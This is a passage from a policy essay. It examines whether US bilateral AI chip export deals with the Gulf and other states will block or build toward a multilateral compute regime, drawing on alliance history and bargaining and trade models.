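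A system that sells access for investment pledges will tend to pass over the many poorer countries that have little to offer. Ereli places much of sub-Saharan Africa, South and Southeast Asia and Latin America at the bottom of a hierarchy of compute, where unreliable electricity and scarce capital keep large data centres out of reach. Ereli favours treating compute partly as a global public good, and discusses a proposal for an "AI Gavi", modelled on the alliance that finances vaccines for developing countries.

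A multilateral regime would still leave countries dependent, because the chips would come from the same few companies. But common rules could limit the reasons for which Washington may cut a country off, and Ereli's complaint about alignment is largely that no such limits exist.

### Four routes to lock-in

These arguments describe several processes that could make the deals permanent. They can operate separately, and each fails under different conditions.

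**Partners may try to protect their privileged access.** A Gulf company that can rent out compute its neighbours lack earns more while the shortage lasts, which gives its government a reason to oppose a general rule that would supply everyone. Some economists find that tariff preferences slow general tariff cuts in much the same way. Companies may develop the same interest. Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying rose almost sevenfold between 2024 and 2025, according to Bauerle Danzman, who argues that firms invest in political access when officials have discretion over who may sell. This argument assumes that partners value exclusivity more than security of supply. A government that has spent billions on a data centre may fear a cut-off more than competition, and would then want rules that bind Washington.

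**Bilateral deals let the United States act alone.** Washington can offer chips for one purpose and later withhold them for another. Under joint procedures, it would have to give reasons and might be outvoted. This argument assumes that the United States can keep controlling supply without much help. Bauerle Danzman doubts this, because the chip supply chain is much less centralised than the dollar system. Nearly 30 percent of sales by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, go to China, and the Netherlands has less reason to restrict them if Washington sells its own exemptions. If allies began to withdraw cooperation, Washington might have to offer them a say in decisions.

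**Secret and varied terms cannot be merged.** Secrecy leaves treaty drafters without a text to copy and keeps governments from knowing whether their neighbours got better treatment. Benvenisti similarly complained that secrecy in the Pacific and transatlantic trade talks excluded people whom the rules would affect. Publication alone would not help if one state had offered investment for access and another a military concession, since equal terms would take away something one of them had negotiated. This obstacle is serious only if the deals differ in substance. If the security clauses are as similar as Commerce suggests, governments could publish and combine them, leaving out what each state gave in return for access.

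**Bilateral deals draw officials away from multilateral institutions.** Governments send their best AI officials where they can get chips, so multilateral bodies such as UN forums lose people and influence. This argument assumes that those officials would otherwise have worked on shared rules for compute, which is doubtful because hardly any multilateral institution dealt with access to compute. Ereli observes that the AI summits and the G7 process concentrated on safety risks and regulatory standards. The loss would be greater for future institutions, which need governments willing to spend time designing them.

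### Discretion as a means of enforcement

Defenders of the deals reply that Washington needs discretion to stop chips from reaching China. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, call the threat of refusing future export licences the government's strongest tool for securing compliance. AI chips need replacing after three to five years, so a partner that breaks its promises risks losing access to the next generation. BIS can also act on intelligence it could not share with a committee, and can stop a shipment without waiting for thirty governments to agree on what happened.

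This is a good argument for a power to suspend exports quickly. It does not support letting Washington also choose the partners, keep the terms secret or ask for unrelated concessions. A common agreement could let a supplier suspend exports immediately and require it to justify the decision to other members afterwards. That would slow enforcement only where the supplier could not defend its decision.

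Wide discretion can weaken the threat to cut off chips, because a partner has most reason to comply when compliance protects its supply. Bauerle Danzman recounts that in March 2026 Trump threatened to end all trade with Spain because it would not let American forces use joint bases for strikes on Iran. A state that expects to lose its chips over a dispute of that kind gains less from guarding them carefully. Discretion also allows Washington to overlook a breach by a valuable investor.

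Gulf states also have leverage. Just Security noted in 2025 that they could respond to a dispute by freezing payments, returning to Chinese suppliers or trying to seize the chips. As they receive more chips, a refusal to send more takes longer to hurt them. The enforcement argument is therefore strongest for chips that have not shipped and weakens as the installed stock grows. Once that stock is large, inspectors on site would be more useful than a licence officer in Washington.

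### What entrenchment would look like

The four routes predict different things, some of which outsiders could observe within a few years.

| Route | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Partners defend privilege | Gulf governments resist equal access for neighbours | They ask for common terms, even at the cost of their advantage |
| Washington keeps the lever | It rejects outside review and uses chips in unrelated disputes | It accepts a procedure that can delay or reverse a cut-off |
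| Terms cannot be merged | New deals remain secret and their security clauses diverge | Governments publish a shared security text |
| Attention moves away | Partners take disputes to Washington one by one, and joint bodies lose staff | Joint bodies gain staff and duties as deals multiply |

Singapore offers an early case of a country seeking a bilateral remedy for a grievance it shared with others. Just Security suggested in 2025 that Washington might impose licence requirements on more countries to recreate the leverage it had in the Gulf. In November 2026, BIS imposed them on Singapore and four other states. Within weeks, Singapore and the United States had agreed to follow up on arrangements for "continued trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

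The Pax Silica declaration of the same month counts against the entrenchment view, since the United States made a commitment to a group. But the commitment was light, and about a week later Washington announced its separate deal with Qatar.

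## Views that put the decisive step elsewhere

Optimists and critics of the chip deals agree that the deals will strongly affect whether a wider regime emerges. Other writers doubt this. Some think the decisive step lies with the states that make chips and chip-making machines, some with the United States and China, and some with the countries that import AI and could bargain for it together.

### Producers first

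A deal with Qatar does not stop a reseller elsewhere from shipping chips to China or a Dutch company from selling the machines that make them. Advocates of a producer coalition therefore want the states that control the supply chain to agree on common rules before anyone attempts a global regime.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that chips will remain a chokepoint. Smugglers reportedly move them through third countries, and developers such as China's DeepSeek have learned to do more with less compute. The paper proposes controls at three layers. Governments would set compute thresholds for training powerful models, restrict inference (the running of a trained model) by query, scale and user, and verify who accesses frontier systems through the cloud. Evading all three at once is much harder than evading one. But if each government designs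 its own version, evaders can exploit the gaps between jurisdictions, so the layers work only with a shared architecture backed by alliances.

Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* proposes a "CoCom 2.0", named after the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. Its members would be the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, which would start by controlling chip-making equipment and later extend their controls to the rest of the supply chain. Poor coordination has recently weakened such controls. In 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict certain lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, but the Netherlands did not extend its controls to the older models until September 2024. Chinese firms stockpiled those machines in the meantime and have used them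 to make more advanced chips.

Both proposals aim to hold China back, and neither explains how the coalition would become a global regime. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, which relies on nearly the same producers, is a possible next step.

On this view, Washington has acted in the wrong order. The producers should first agree on a shared standard, and the terms for buyers should follow from it. A deal with a Gulf state helps only if it anticipates that standard, and it can also do damage. Chatham House complains that the Trump administration relaxed its chip controls while Congress pushed for tighter ones, which left the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan.

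The plan is weakest where it relies on allies to keep accepting economic losses. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the controls hurt some allied economies much more than others, and that a common regime will last only if the United States acknowledges and offsets those losses. Congress has instead considered threatening allies with the MATCH Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would claim jurisdiction over chip-making tools from allies that failed to match American restrictions within 240 days. The Dutch cabinet objects that this would infringe sovereignty. China issued regulations in April that let it forbid companies operating there to comply with such claims, so the Dutch toolmaker ASML could find it impossible to obey both American and Chinese law.

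Just Security replies that the problem disappears once allies adopt equivalent controls in their own law. Washington would no longer need to apply its rules abroad, China would lose its grounds for retaliating against foreign firms, and no member's companies would lose sales to a competitor in another member state. This answers the complaint about unfair competition within the coalition, but it does not meet Park's demand for compensation, because companies would still lose revenue from China.

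The coalition might begin with bilateral deals. A trade agreement between the United States and Taiwan already offers Taiwan better access to the American market and obliges it to write the foreign direct product rule into its own regulations. Just Security suggests similar agreements with others. These would differ from the Gulf deals because Washington needs the cooperation of chip producers in a way that it does not need Qatar's.

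### Washington and Beijing first

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, made the clearest recent case for starting with China in a May 2026 interview with The Wire China. He had supported the chip controls in 2023, but changed his position after eight days in China and about 30 conversations in which people raised AI safety without prompting. He envisions an agreement under which the US and Chinese governments would review AI models before release, roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and would end the publication of powerful models' weights. He argues that everyone else would then have to sign up, because there is "no other country in the world that has an independent tech stack".

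The argument does not require the two powers to trust each other. Mallaby points out that during the Cold War, deterrence dealt with the rivalry between Washington and Moscow, while a separate non-proliferation regime kept nuclear weapons from terrorists. Washington and Beijing now share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from criminals. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* also predicts that the world will follow once the two lead, and proposes a treaty that would restrict development only when models come close to posing global threats.

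*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an agreement led by an executive council. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and it could later admit others. Countries in the agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The two powers would attract nearly all other states with security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, and could impose sanctions on those that refused. The council would restrain the United States far more than any chip deal does, because China would have an equal say. But most countries in the agreement would be bound by rules that a few governments could change.

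Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, use game theory to argue that the two powers could cooperate. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a rabbit alone. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both stable, because neither hunter gains by switching alone. To choose the stag, each must trust the other to do the same, and talks can build that trust. The comparison holds only if neither government prefers a lead over the other to mutual restraint. A government that does has reason to break the agreement even when it expects the other to keep it.

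If the decisive step is an agreement with China, it matters little whether Qatar receives 300,000 chips or 30,000, but the deals still affect such an agreement in two ways. First, access to chips is something Washington could offer Beijing. Mallaby would consider loosening export controls in return for a safety agreement, because the controls have left China only about six months behind. Washington has already made part of that concession by allowing H200 sales. Second, the deals would matter for enforcement. The draft agreement forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside monitored facilities, so practically every data centre in the Gulf would need inspectors. Its drafters estimate that restraint by the United States and China alone would last only until the next developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. Third states therefore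 have a good deal of influence on whether the agreement works, though perhaps little on whether it is reached.

Reaching the agreement is the hard part, and its drafters concede that the political will does not exist. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding, enforceable commitments are probably out of reach for now. Sheehan recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer out of self-interest and the two exchange testing methods and warnings. Sheehan would also refuse to trade chips for safety, because a government that treats safety as a concession will work on it half-heartedly. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) also rejects such a trade and instead supports a narrow conversation about the most extreme risks. Two of Mallaby's acquaintances raise other doubts. Jack Goldsmith of Harvard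 Law School observes that a treaty can define a nuclear weapon much more easily than an unacceptable use of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, expects the American lead in compute to grow, which makes concessions now look premature.

Mallaby answers that Washington reached agreements with the Soviet Union under Khrushchev, whom nobody considered reliable. That is a fair reply to the objection about trust, but it does not address Goldsmith's objection or McGuire's forecast. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but a dialogue fits Sheehan's modest plan at least as well as Mallaby's.

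Other states also would not necessarily have to follow, because the United States does not have an independent technology stack either. Its leading chips come from Taiwan and depend on Dutch and Japanese machines, so these suppliers could ask for something in return.

### Buyers who bargain together

Writers use "middle powers" to mean countries that have substantial wealth, industry or technology but cannot match the United States or China in AI. These countries usually negotiate alone with Washington or an American company. If they pooled their demand and the parts of the supply chain they control, they might get common terms that none could get on its own.

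Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, starts from the view that they should stop trying to build frontier models. Even their most ambitious projects, according to Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, would only reach the computing capacity America had a year earlier. They should import AI under long-term agreements instead, and protect themselves against three distinct risks:

- A supplier may raise prices or hold back its best models. The remedy is software and contracts that let the customer switch.
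- A supplier short of compute may serve its own training runs or domestic customers first. Nobody can stockpile AI capability, so importers need several suppliers in different places.
- A supplier may cut a country off altogether. Secure domestic data centres for sensitive work would soften the blow, as would a less capable developer, such as France's Mistral, that several allies keep as a fallback.

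Qatar's deal gives some protection against rationing, because nobody can quickly redirect chips installed in Doha to a training run in Texas. It gives much less protection against a cut-off, which Leicht calls a nuclear option that would ruin the exporter's credibility. But a milder version has already happened. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), an American export-control directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls.

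Proposals for joint action differ in what the members would pool. Leicht, in *The Future of AI Export Deals*, suggests consortia of buyers who know what they need, since AI developers lack the capacity to work out demand country by country. Buyers would need to organise early, because a country that has bought a data centre is largely stuck with it. Brookings proposes using public purchasing. EU authorities spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods, works and services, compared with the €10 billion of public money on offer for Europe's planned AI "gigafactories". If European, Japanese and South Korean governments committed a share of their purchases to each other's suppliers, companies could borrow against the orders. The first targets would be hospitals, power grids and ports, where control of a system matters more than its price. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards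 trusted minilateral coalitions*, recommends small groups whose members fill complementary niches in the supply chain, so that no member can put pressure on the rest.

This view implies that the lack of ties among Washington's partners matters more than the terms of any one chip deal. There are early signs of interest in building such ties. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds middle powers increasingly aware that they need to cooperate, and AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* presents Gulf partnerships as a practical way for Europe to diversify its compute providers. Yet a European company that rents American chips in Abu Dhabi has a new provider but is still subject to US export rules.

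Washington can also punish coordination. Brookings expects it to threaten licence conditions on chips, stricter cloud contracts or tariffs, and to use security ties to discourage members. A draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August 2026 would tell signatories of Pax Silica that they may not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is not publicly known whether the department sent the letter, but the wording could cover a buyers' club that had nothing to do with China. Members also have their own reasons to act separately. European states compete to host data centres, and Japan's flagship project for industrial AI will run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

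The usual reply is that the dependence is mutual, because American AI needs European lithography and optics and Korean memory chips. Among advocates, Leicht wants middle powers to use such bottlenecks aggressively, while Brookings warns that using them to apply pressure would provoke the confrontation middle powers are trying to avoid. Liu's own example suggests that using the leverage weakens it. After Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea developed its own industry. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, makes the opposite criticism of Leicht, calling integration with American AI companies "a recipe for further capture".

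A coalition that begins with shared purchasing seems more likely to survive than one that begins with threats to withhold lithography machines, but it would still supply only part of a multilateral regime. Buyers could win limits on Washington's freedom to cut them off, but their proposals concern access to AI much more than inspection of how anyone uses it.

### Six points in dispute

The positions can now be compared on the six questions they disagree about. Few writers address all six, so some entries are inferred from what a position's argument requires.

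| Disputed point | Build on the deals | Deals entrench discretion | Producers first | Washington and Beijing first | Buyers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the hub share control? | Gradually, to gain legitimacy and spread the work | No, because separate deals spare it the need | With allies whose factories it needs | With China, which it cannot compel | Only under joint pressure |
| What do partners want after a deal? | Equal terms that also bind their rivals | To keep their private advantage | Buyers matter less than producers, who want compensation | Their wishes count for little | Protection from cut-offs, and so allies |
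| Can others take over the monitoring? | Yes, staff and methods carry over | Unlikely while reports go only to Washington | Yes, if producers share standards from the start | In part, but each power will also verify for itself | Largely unaddressed |
| Do coalitions widen? | Yes, as outsiders seek chips | Only in name, while real bargaining stays bilateral | Yes, from chip-making tools outwards | Yes, once both powers have joined | Yes, from a few committed members |
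| How long do deals last? | Long enough, if new administrations keep the main terms | Single deals may lapse, but the pattern persists | Not long without allied laws behind them | It hardly matters before a US–China agreement | Too uncertain to rely on without fallbacks |
| Do rival blocs form? | American supply keeps partners out of China's orbit | Pressure may push some partners towards China | A bloc against China is the starting point | Yes, unless the two powers agree | Yes, unless middle powers preserve a choice |

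## Why a dominant state chooses separate deals

A multilateral chip regime would require the United States to give up some of its discretion and accept common rules, and the positions above differ on whether it ever would. It faced a similar choice after 1945, when it built one alliance for Western Europe and separate ones for East Asia. Political scientists still argue about why. Other scholars have modelled when a leading state gains from dealing with its partners one at a time.

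### The price of equal terms

In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, Thompson and Verdier (2014) model a founding state that compensates other states for changing their behaviour, and can do so through one multilateral agreement or separate bilateral ones. A multilateral agreement offers everyone the same terms, which must be generous enough to attract the most reluctant member. The other members therefore get more than they would have settled for, an excess Thompson and Verdier call the "member surplus". Separate agreements give each partner only what it needs to agree, but the founder has to negotiate and maintain every one of them.

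Suppose that compliance costs three partners 2, 4 and 8. Under equal terms the founder pays each of them 8, or 24 in all. Tailored payments come to 14, so the member surplus is 10. If each separate negotiation costs *b* and a single multilateral negotiation costs *M*, separate deals are cheaper when

14 + 3*b* < 24 + *M*, which means *b* < (10 + *M*)/3.

With *M* at 2, separate deals win as long as each costs less than 4 to negotiate.

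Whether separate deals lose their appeal as partners multiply depends on who joins. With *M* still at 2, a fourth partner with a cost of 8 lowers the limit on *b* from 4 to 3. A fourth partner with a cost of 2 raises it to 4.5, because under equal terms the founder would have to overpay that partner too. A very reluctant partner, with a cost of 16, raises it to 9. In general, the limit equals the gap between the highest cost and the average cost, plus each partner's share of *M*. That share shrinks as the group grows, unless a bigger conference costs much more to run. Washington would therefore lean towards a common agreement with thirty similar partners, but might not with thirty very different ones.

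Standard clauses make a multilateral treaty easier to draft, but they also remove one of Washington's reasons for wanting one, which optimists about the chip deals tend to overlook. Suppose each separate negotiation costs 5. Separate deals then cost 29 in total and the multilateral agreement costs 26, so the founder prefers the multilateral agreement. If standard clauses cut the cost of each separate negotiation to 2, separate deals cost only 20 in total, less than the multilateral agreement would cost even if the clauses made negotiating it free. Thompson and Verdier find this pattern in foreign investment, where model texts lowered the cost of negotiating bilateral treaties and states concluded more than 2,700 of them without agreeing on a general one.

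The founder can also combine the two forms by offering the first two partners a common agreement worth 4 to each and signing a separate deal worth 8 with the third. If *M* is 2 and *b* is 3, this costs 21, compared with 23 for three separate deals and 26 for equal terms. Or it could leave the third partner out, which makes sense if that partner's compliance is worth less than the 11 it would cost to obtain. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* likewise treats bilateral threats and bribes as an efficient part of the multilateral nuclear regime.

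This argument assumes the founder knows what compliance costs each partner. If it does not, every partner has reason to claim a cost of 8, and tailored deals lose their advantage. Something like this may have happened with G42, which had reason to put a high value on the Chinese hardware it scrapped. When governments can hide their costs, the founder can avoid haggling over inflated claims by making a single offer open to all.

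The model also fits the chip deals less well because Washington's partners pay Washington too. Suppose three states would pay at most 8, 4 and 2 for access to chips. Washington can collect 14 by charging each a different price. With a single price it can collect at most 8, and only 6 if it wants all three to buy. Bargaining over investment pledges therefore favours separate deals. The case for separate deals is weaker for security terms, since guarding a data centre probably costs Qatar about as much as it costs Saudi Arabia. Washington could use one security text for the whole Gulf and still negotiate chip quantities and investments with each state.

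Multilateralism may save less negotiation than Thompson and Verdier suppose. They point out that 100 countries would need 4,950 agreements to link every pair, but a single state that wants agreements with the other 99 needs only 99. According to Weber (1992), in *Shaping the postwar balance of power*, the United States could have distributed Marshall Plan aid to Europe with much less negotiation through bilateral agreements, because the multilateral plan required sixteen states to agree. Officials also do not always weigh the negotiation each form requires. Blum (2008), in *Bilateralism, Multilateralism, and the Architecture of International Law*, observes that they often prefer one form out of political or bureaucratic habit.

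Companies can also influence the choice. De Bièvre and van Ommeren (2021), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Institutional Choice*, argue that firms selling differentiated products often like segmented markets and so favour bilateral trade agreements. Chipmakers sell highly differentiated products, so although they want a single set of compliance rules, they may not want a single set of rules on who can buy.

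Thompson and Verdier also respond to Benvenisti and Downs's view that powerful states use separate deals to keep weaker ones apart. They argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because powerful states often let weaker ones negotiate as a group. But Thompson and Verdier's model assumes that the members cannot organise a joint response to the founder's offer, so it leaves out the coordination that Benvenisti and Downs think separate deals are mainly designed to prevent.

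### Bargaining in sequence

A deal with one state can also change the bargaining position of states that don't yet have one. *Negotiating free trade* (Aghion, Antràs and Helpman 2007) models a leader that can make a single joint offer to two followers or approach them one at a time. A follower accepts any offer that leaves it at least as well off as refusing would, and the leader keeps the remaining gains.

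Suppose an agreement among a leader and two followers is worth 30 in total, and that without any agreement the leader has 10 and each follower has 6. If the leader bargains with both followers at once, it gives them 6 each and keeps 18. If it instead signs up follower A first, for 6, and this draws business away from follower B, B might be left with only 3 outside the agreement. B will then join for 3, and the leader keeps 21. But if a deal with either follower raised what the other had outside the agreement to 8, the second follower would join only for 8. The leader would then keep only 16, so it would do better to bargain with both at once.

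Aghion and colleagues show that the leader prefers to bargain with two followers one at a time if being left out would hurt at least one of them, and with both together if being left out would benefit both. When it bargains one at a time, it leaves the follower that exclusion would hurt most until last. The leader also has reason to make exclusion more harmful. Singapore's talks with Washington after the new licence requirements of November 2026 fit this pattern, although BIS said its concern was leakage to China.

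In the basic model, a refusal ends the talks, but in practice Washington could turn to Riyadh if Abu Dhabi refused. If exclusion would reduce either follower's position to 3, and A believes that the leader would sign with B instead, A will accept a deal that leaves it with 3. The leader then keeps 24.

The case for bargaining in sequence fits access to chips, because data centres and investment go to states that have it. Limits on AI development may instead benefit states that stay out. If some states banned large training runs, developers could move to states without a ban, which Belfield calls "compute havens". Aghion and colleagues note that environmental agreements also benefit states that stay out. Washington could therefore have good reason to sell chips one country at a time but negotiate limits on AI with all countries at once, so experience with chip deals need not lead to a multilateral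 agreement on limits. Belfield proposes denying chips to states outside such an agreement to discourage them from staying out.

In the model, bargaining in sequence still ends with everyone in one agreement, as long as that agreement is worth more in total than any partial arrangement. Otherwise, the leader may stop early. Suppose the leader and A are worth 28 together while B remains outside with 3. The leader keeps 22 if it stops there and 21 if it admits B, so the first deal blocks the wider agreement. Separate negotiations can also produce a general agreement that a single conference could not. A leader that already had 19 without any agreement would reject a joint bargain worth 18 to it, but might accept a sequence of deals worth 21.

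Even if every state had a chip deal with Washington, the partners would still have no agreement with each other. Aghion and colleagues find that in this situation the leader makes the same payments under separate deals as under a common agreement. The leader chooses the common agreement only because it creates more total value, and the leader keeps the difference. In trade, the extra value comes from commerce among the partners. For chips, it would have to come from something like shared inspections or fewer loopholes, and it would have to exceed what Washington loses by giving up discretion.

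The leader must also be able to commit to what it will offer later partners, because later deals may make the first partner's deal more or less valuable. If it cannot, the first partner may refuse terms it would otherwise accept. In 2025 the UAE had no published guarantee about what its neighbours would get, and Qatar has since received far larger approvals.

### Controlling allies in Asia

In the post-war alliances, the United States also wanted to control what its partners did, a motive that these models leave out. In *Powerplay*, Cha (2010) uses the title word for an unequal alliance designed to give the larger state as much control as possible over the smaller one's actions. The United States wanted anti-communist allies in South Korea and Taiwan, but Syngman Rhee hoped to conquer North Korea and Chiang Kai-shek hoped to retake mainland China. Either might have dragged the United States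 into a war. American officials also believed that if one small country fell to communism, others would follow, so they felt unable to abandon these leaders.

Washington chose to make its Asian allies dependent on the United States. In a talk published as Carnegie Council's *Powerplay* (2016), Cha explains that Washington gave each ally political, economic and military support and adjusted it when the ally seemed likely to misbehave. Eisenhower, for instance, withheld a shipment of planes until Chiang promised to stop funding guerrillas in Burma. Rhee, Chiang and the Philippine president Elpidio Quirino all proposed some kind of Asian NATO, but Washington showed little enthusiasm because a multilateral alliance would have weakened this control.

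Japan was different because nobody in Washington feared that its leaders would start a war. American officials wanted the region's only great power as an ally, and the envoy John Foster Dulles explored placing Japan in a group of Pacific states. Australia and New Zealand still feared Japan and preferred that the United States control it through a bilateral alliance. Japan knew of this distrust and also preferred to deal with Washington alone. Acharya (2005), in *Why Is There No NATO in Asia?*, gives Asian preferences still more weight, attributing the absence of a regional alliance to an Asian norm against collective defence.

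A chip licence works much like Eisenhower's shipment of planes. Washington can hold back the next delivery until the partner removes Chinese equipment or drops a suspect customer, and it would lose some of that control if other states had a vote. But the Gulf states have more freedom than Rhee or Chiang had, because they pay for their chips, can invest elsewhere, and may in time be able to buy from China. The danger is also different, since a diverted chip can strengthen China but will not by itself draw the United States into a war. Control does not explain the separate technology agreements with close allies such as Britain and Japan.

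Cha's history also suggests that separate deals can delay wider ones for decades. Because Asian governments got what they wanted from Washington, they had little reason to build institutions together, and Japan had little incentive to reconcile with its neighbours. Groups of three or four countries built on the American alliances appeared mainly after the Cold War, and dealt with practical matters such as relief after the 2004 tsunami. Pax Silica came only seven months after the first Gulf chip deal. America's partners may therefore come together faster this time, though the United States convened the group and is at its centre, as it was in the Asian groups.

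### Equal terms for Europe

A wish for control cannot explain the whole pattern, because the United States accepted less control in Europe. Hemmer and Katzenstein (2002) try to explain this difference in *Why is There No NATO in Asia?*. Western Europe was also weak after the war, so if the imbalance of power were the only cause, Washington should have dealt with its states separately too. The type of threat does not explain the difference either. Washington ran the Marshall Plan multilaterally when it mainly feared communist subversion in Europe. After an actual invasion in Korea, it strengthened NATO but built no equivalent in Asia.

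Hemmer and Katzenstein argue that American officials saw Europeans as roughly equal members of their own community, who deserved a say and could be trusted with it, but regarded Asians as alien and in some ways inferior. Their explanation also includes material factors, such as the expectation that Europe would recover its strength while most Asian allies would stay weak. They admit that the evidence on identification is sketchy. Hatch (2021) also combines cultural identity with power. The identity explanation has trouble accounting for Latin America, where the United States formed multilateral security arrangements in the same period.

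The chip deals offer little support for the theory that identity decides the form of an agreement. If it did, Washington would have bargained separately with the Gulf monarchies and drawn up a common agreement with its closest allies. But Britain, Japan and South Korea each received a separate document, and the multi-country Pax Silica includes Qatar. The AI Diffusion Rule fits the theory better because it put close allies in a favored group, although Washington wrote that rule alone.

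Weber attributes NATO to what American officials wanted Europe to become. Many of them thought a world divided between two superpowers would be dangerous. George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, wanted independent centres of power to develop in Europe and Asia as quickly as possible. His colleague John Hickerson described the aim as a European organisation "strong enough to say no" to both Moscow and Washington. Separate alliances would have kept Europe's states apart. The Soviet Union used them to do this in Eastern Europe, where by early 1948 it had signed treaties with five governments that kept those governments from dealing directly with each other on security.

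By offering NATO members equal terms, the United States gave up something much like Thompson and Verdier's member surplus. Turkey was far more exposed to attack than Britain, and Weber observes that the United States could have asked Turkey for more in return for protection. Instead it promised all members the same protection, though Washington still made most of the alliance's decisions. Weber's distinction between equal treatment and equal power is useful for chips, because the United States could agree to treat all its partners alike without giving them much power over the rules.

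Hemmer and Katzenstein object that Washington also wanted Japan to recover its power but pursued this through a bilateral alliance, so wanting strong partners does not guarantee multilateralism. With chips, Washington largely lacks even that wish. Kratsios wants the whole world to run on American technology, which is nearly the opposite of helping partners gain the ability to refuse it. Protection is also easier to share than chips. A promise to defend Turkey need not weaken Britain's protection, but while supply is short, a processor sent to Doha cannot go to a buyer in Warsaw.

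### Restraint that preserves an advantage

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry gives a more self-interested reason for restraint. He argues that a state at the height of its power can use that power to create institutions that also limit its own conduct. Weaker states then have less reason to fear domination or abandonment, and more reason to accept the order. The leading state gives up some freedom now in return for rules that may keep serving its interests after its lead has shrunk.

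But the American order in East Asia has survived for more than half a century without much multilateral restraint. Ikenberry, in *Between the Eagle and the Dragon*, describes it as a combination of "hard" bilateral security ties and "soft" multilateral groupings. Under a similar arrangement for chips, bilateral deals would govern access, and groups such as Pax Silica would handle less binding matters.

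Ikenberry's argument for restraint also requires a leader that can bind itself. Washington would need to show that a future president could not cancel the rules as easily as the Trump administration set aside the AI Diffusion Rule. Partners can offer commitments too. *'We need allies and collective security'* argues that by committing to collective security, client states reassure their patron that they will defend the status quo. States that buy chips could do something comparable by agreeing to cut off any member that passed chips to China. Washington would then have less need to supervise each state separately.

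### When a hub would switch

Washington could most easily adopt common security terms where its partners' costs are similar or hard to verify. The Gulf already comes close to this. A single published text there would reduce the need for negotiation, though partners would still have no say in whether Washington cut off their chip supply.

A hub has more reason to share decisions when it needs something it cannot get by bargaining separately. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan already have such leverage. Buyers would have to create it by refusing to negotiate alone. In the example with two followers, a joint refusal would reduce the leader's share from as much as 24 to 18. The leader has only 10 without an agreement, so it would still gain by giving in, provided that neither follower accepted a private offer.

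Washington's aim could also change from selling access to limiting how anyone uses compute. Separate deals would then work badly if states that hadn't signed one could profit by taking the business that signatories turned away. The United States has accepted common oversight of a dangerous technology before, when it handed over bilateral nuclear inspections to an international agency.

The choice also depends on whether the United States expects its lead in chips to shrink or grow. An administration that expected Chinese chips to catch up within a few years would have reason to settle common rules while other countries still needed American chips. If it expects the lead to grow, as Chris McGuire does, it can keep its discretion and bargain later from a stronger position.

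## Whether preferential trade agreements help or hinder general rules

A separate deal can change how much both members and outside states would gain from general rules later. Economists have studied this effect mostly in trade, where they can compare thousands of tariffs. A preferential trade agreement (PTA) lowers trade barriers only among its members. Governments formed more than 130 PTAs between 1995 and 2005, more than in the previous fifty years combined, according to *The Clash of Liberalizations* (Karacaovali and Limão 2008).

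Preferential trade agreements (PTAs) are an exception to the main rule of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) now administers. That rule, the most-favoured-nation (MFN) clause, requires a member that lowers a tariff for one country to lower it for every other member too. Each member therefore has a general tariff on each product, which it charges all members to which it has not granted a preference.

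Article XXIV of the GATT permits two kinds of preferential bloc. In a free trade area, members remove tariffs on each other's goods but set their own tariffs on everyone else's. In a customs union, they also share one external tariff. Both kinds of bloc must eliminate duties on substantially all trade between their members, so that governments cannot exchange favours on a few chosen goods. In practice, blocs often keep some internal tariffs. Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas (2008), in *Does Regionalism Affect Trade Liberalization Towards Non-Members?*, call Article XXIV perhaps the least enforced article of the GATT.

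A tariff preference can leave even the country that grants it worse off. In 1950, the economist Jacob Viner distinguished *trade creation*, in which cheaper imports from a partner replace expensive home production, from *trade diversion*, in which a partner's goods replace cheaper goods from elsewhere because only the partner escapes the tariff. Suppose a country charges a tariff of 5 on a product that the cheapest foreign supplier sells for 10, a second supplier sells for 12, and home firms make for 16. Buyers import from the cheapest supplier and pay 15. If the government then removes the tariff for the second supplier alone, buyers switch to that supplier and pay 12. They save 3 per unit, but the treasury loses 5, so the country is 2 worse off. If home firms could make the product for 14, buyers would have bought it at home before the deal, and switching to imports at 12 would save them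 2 without reducing tariff revenue.

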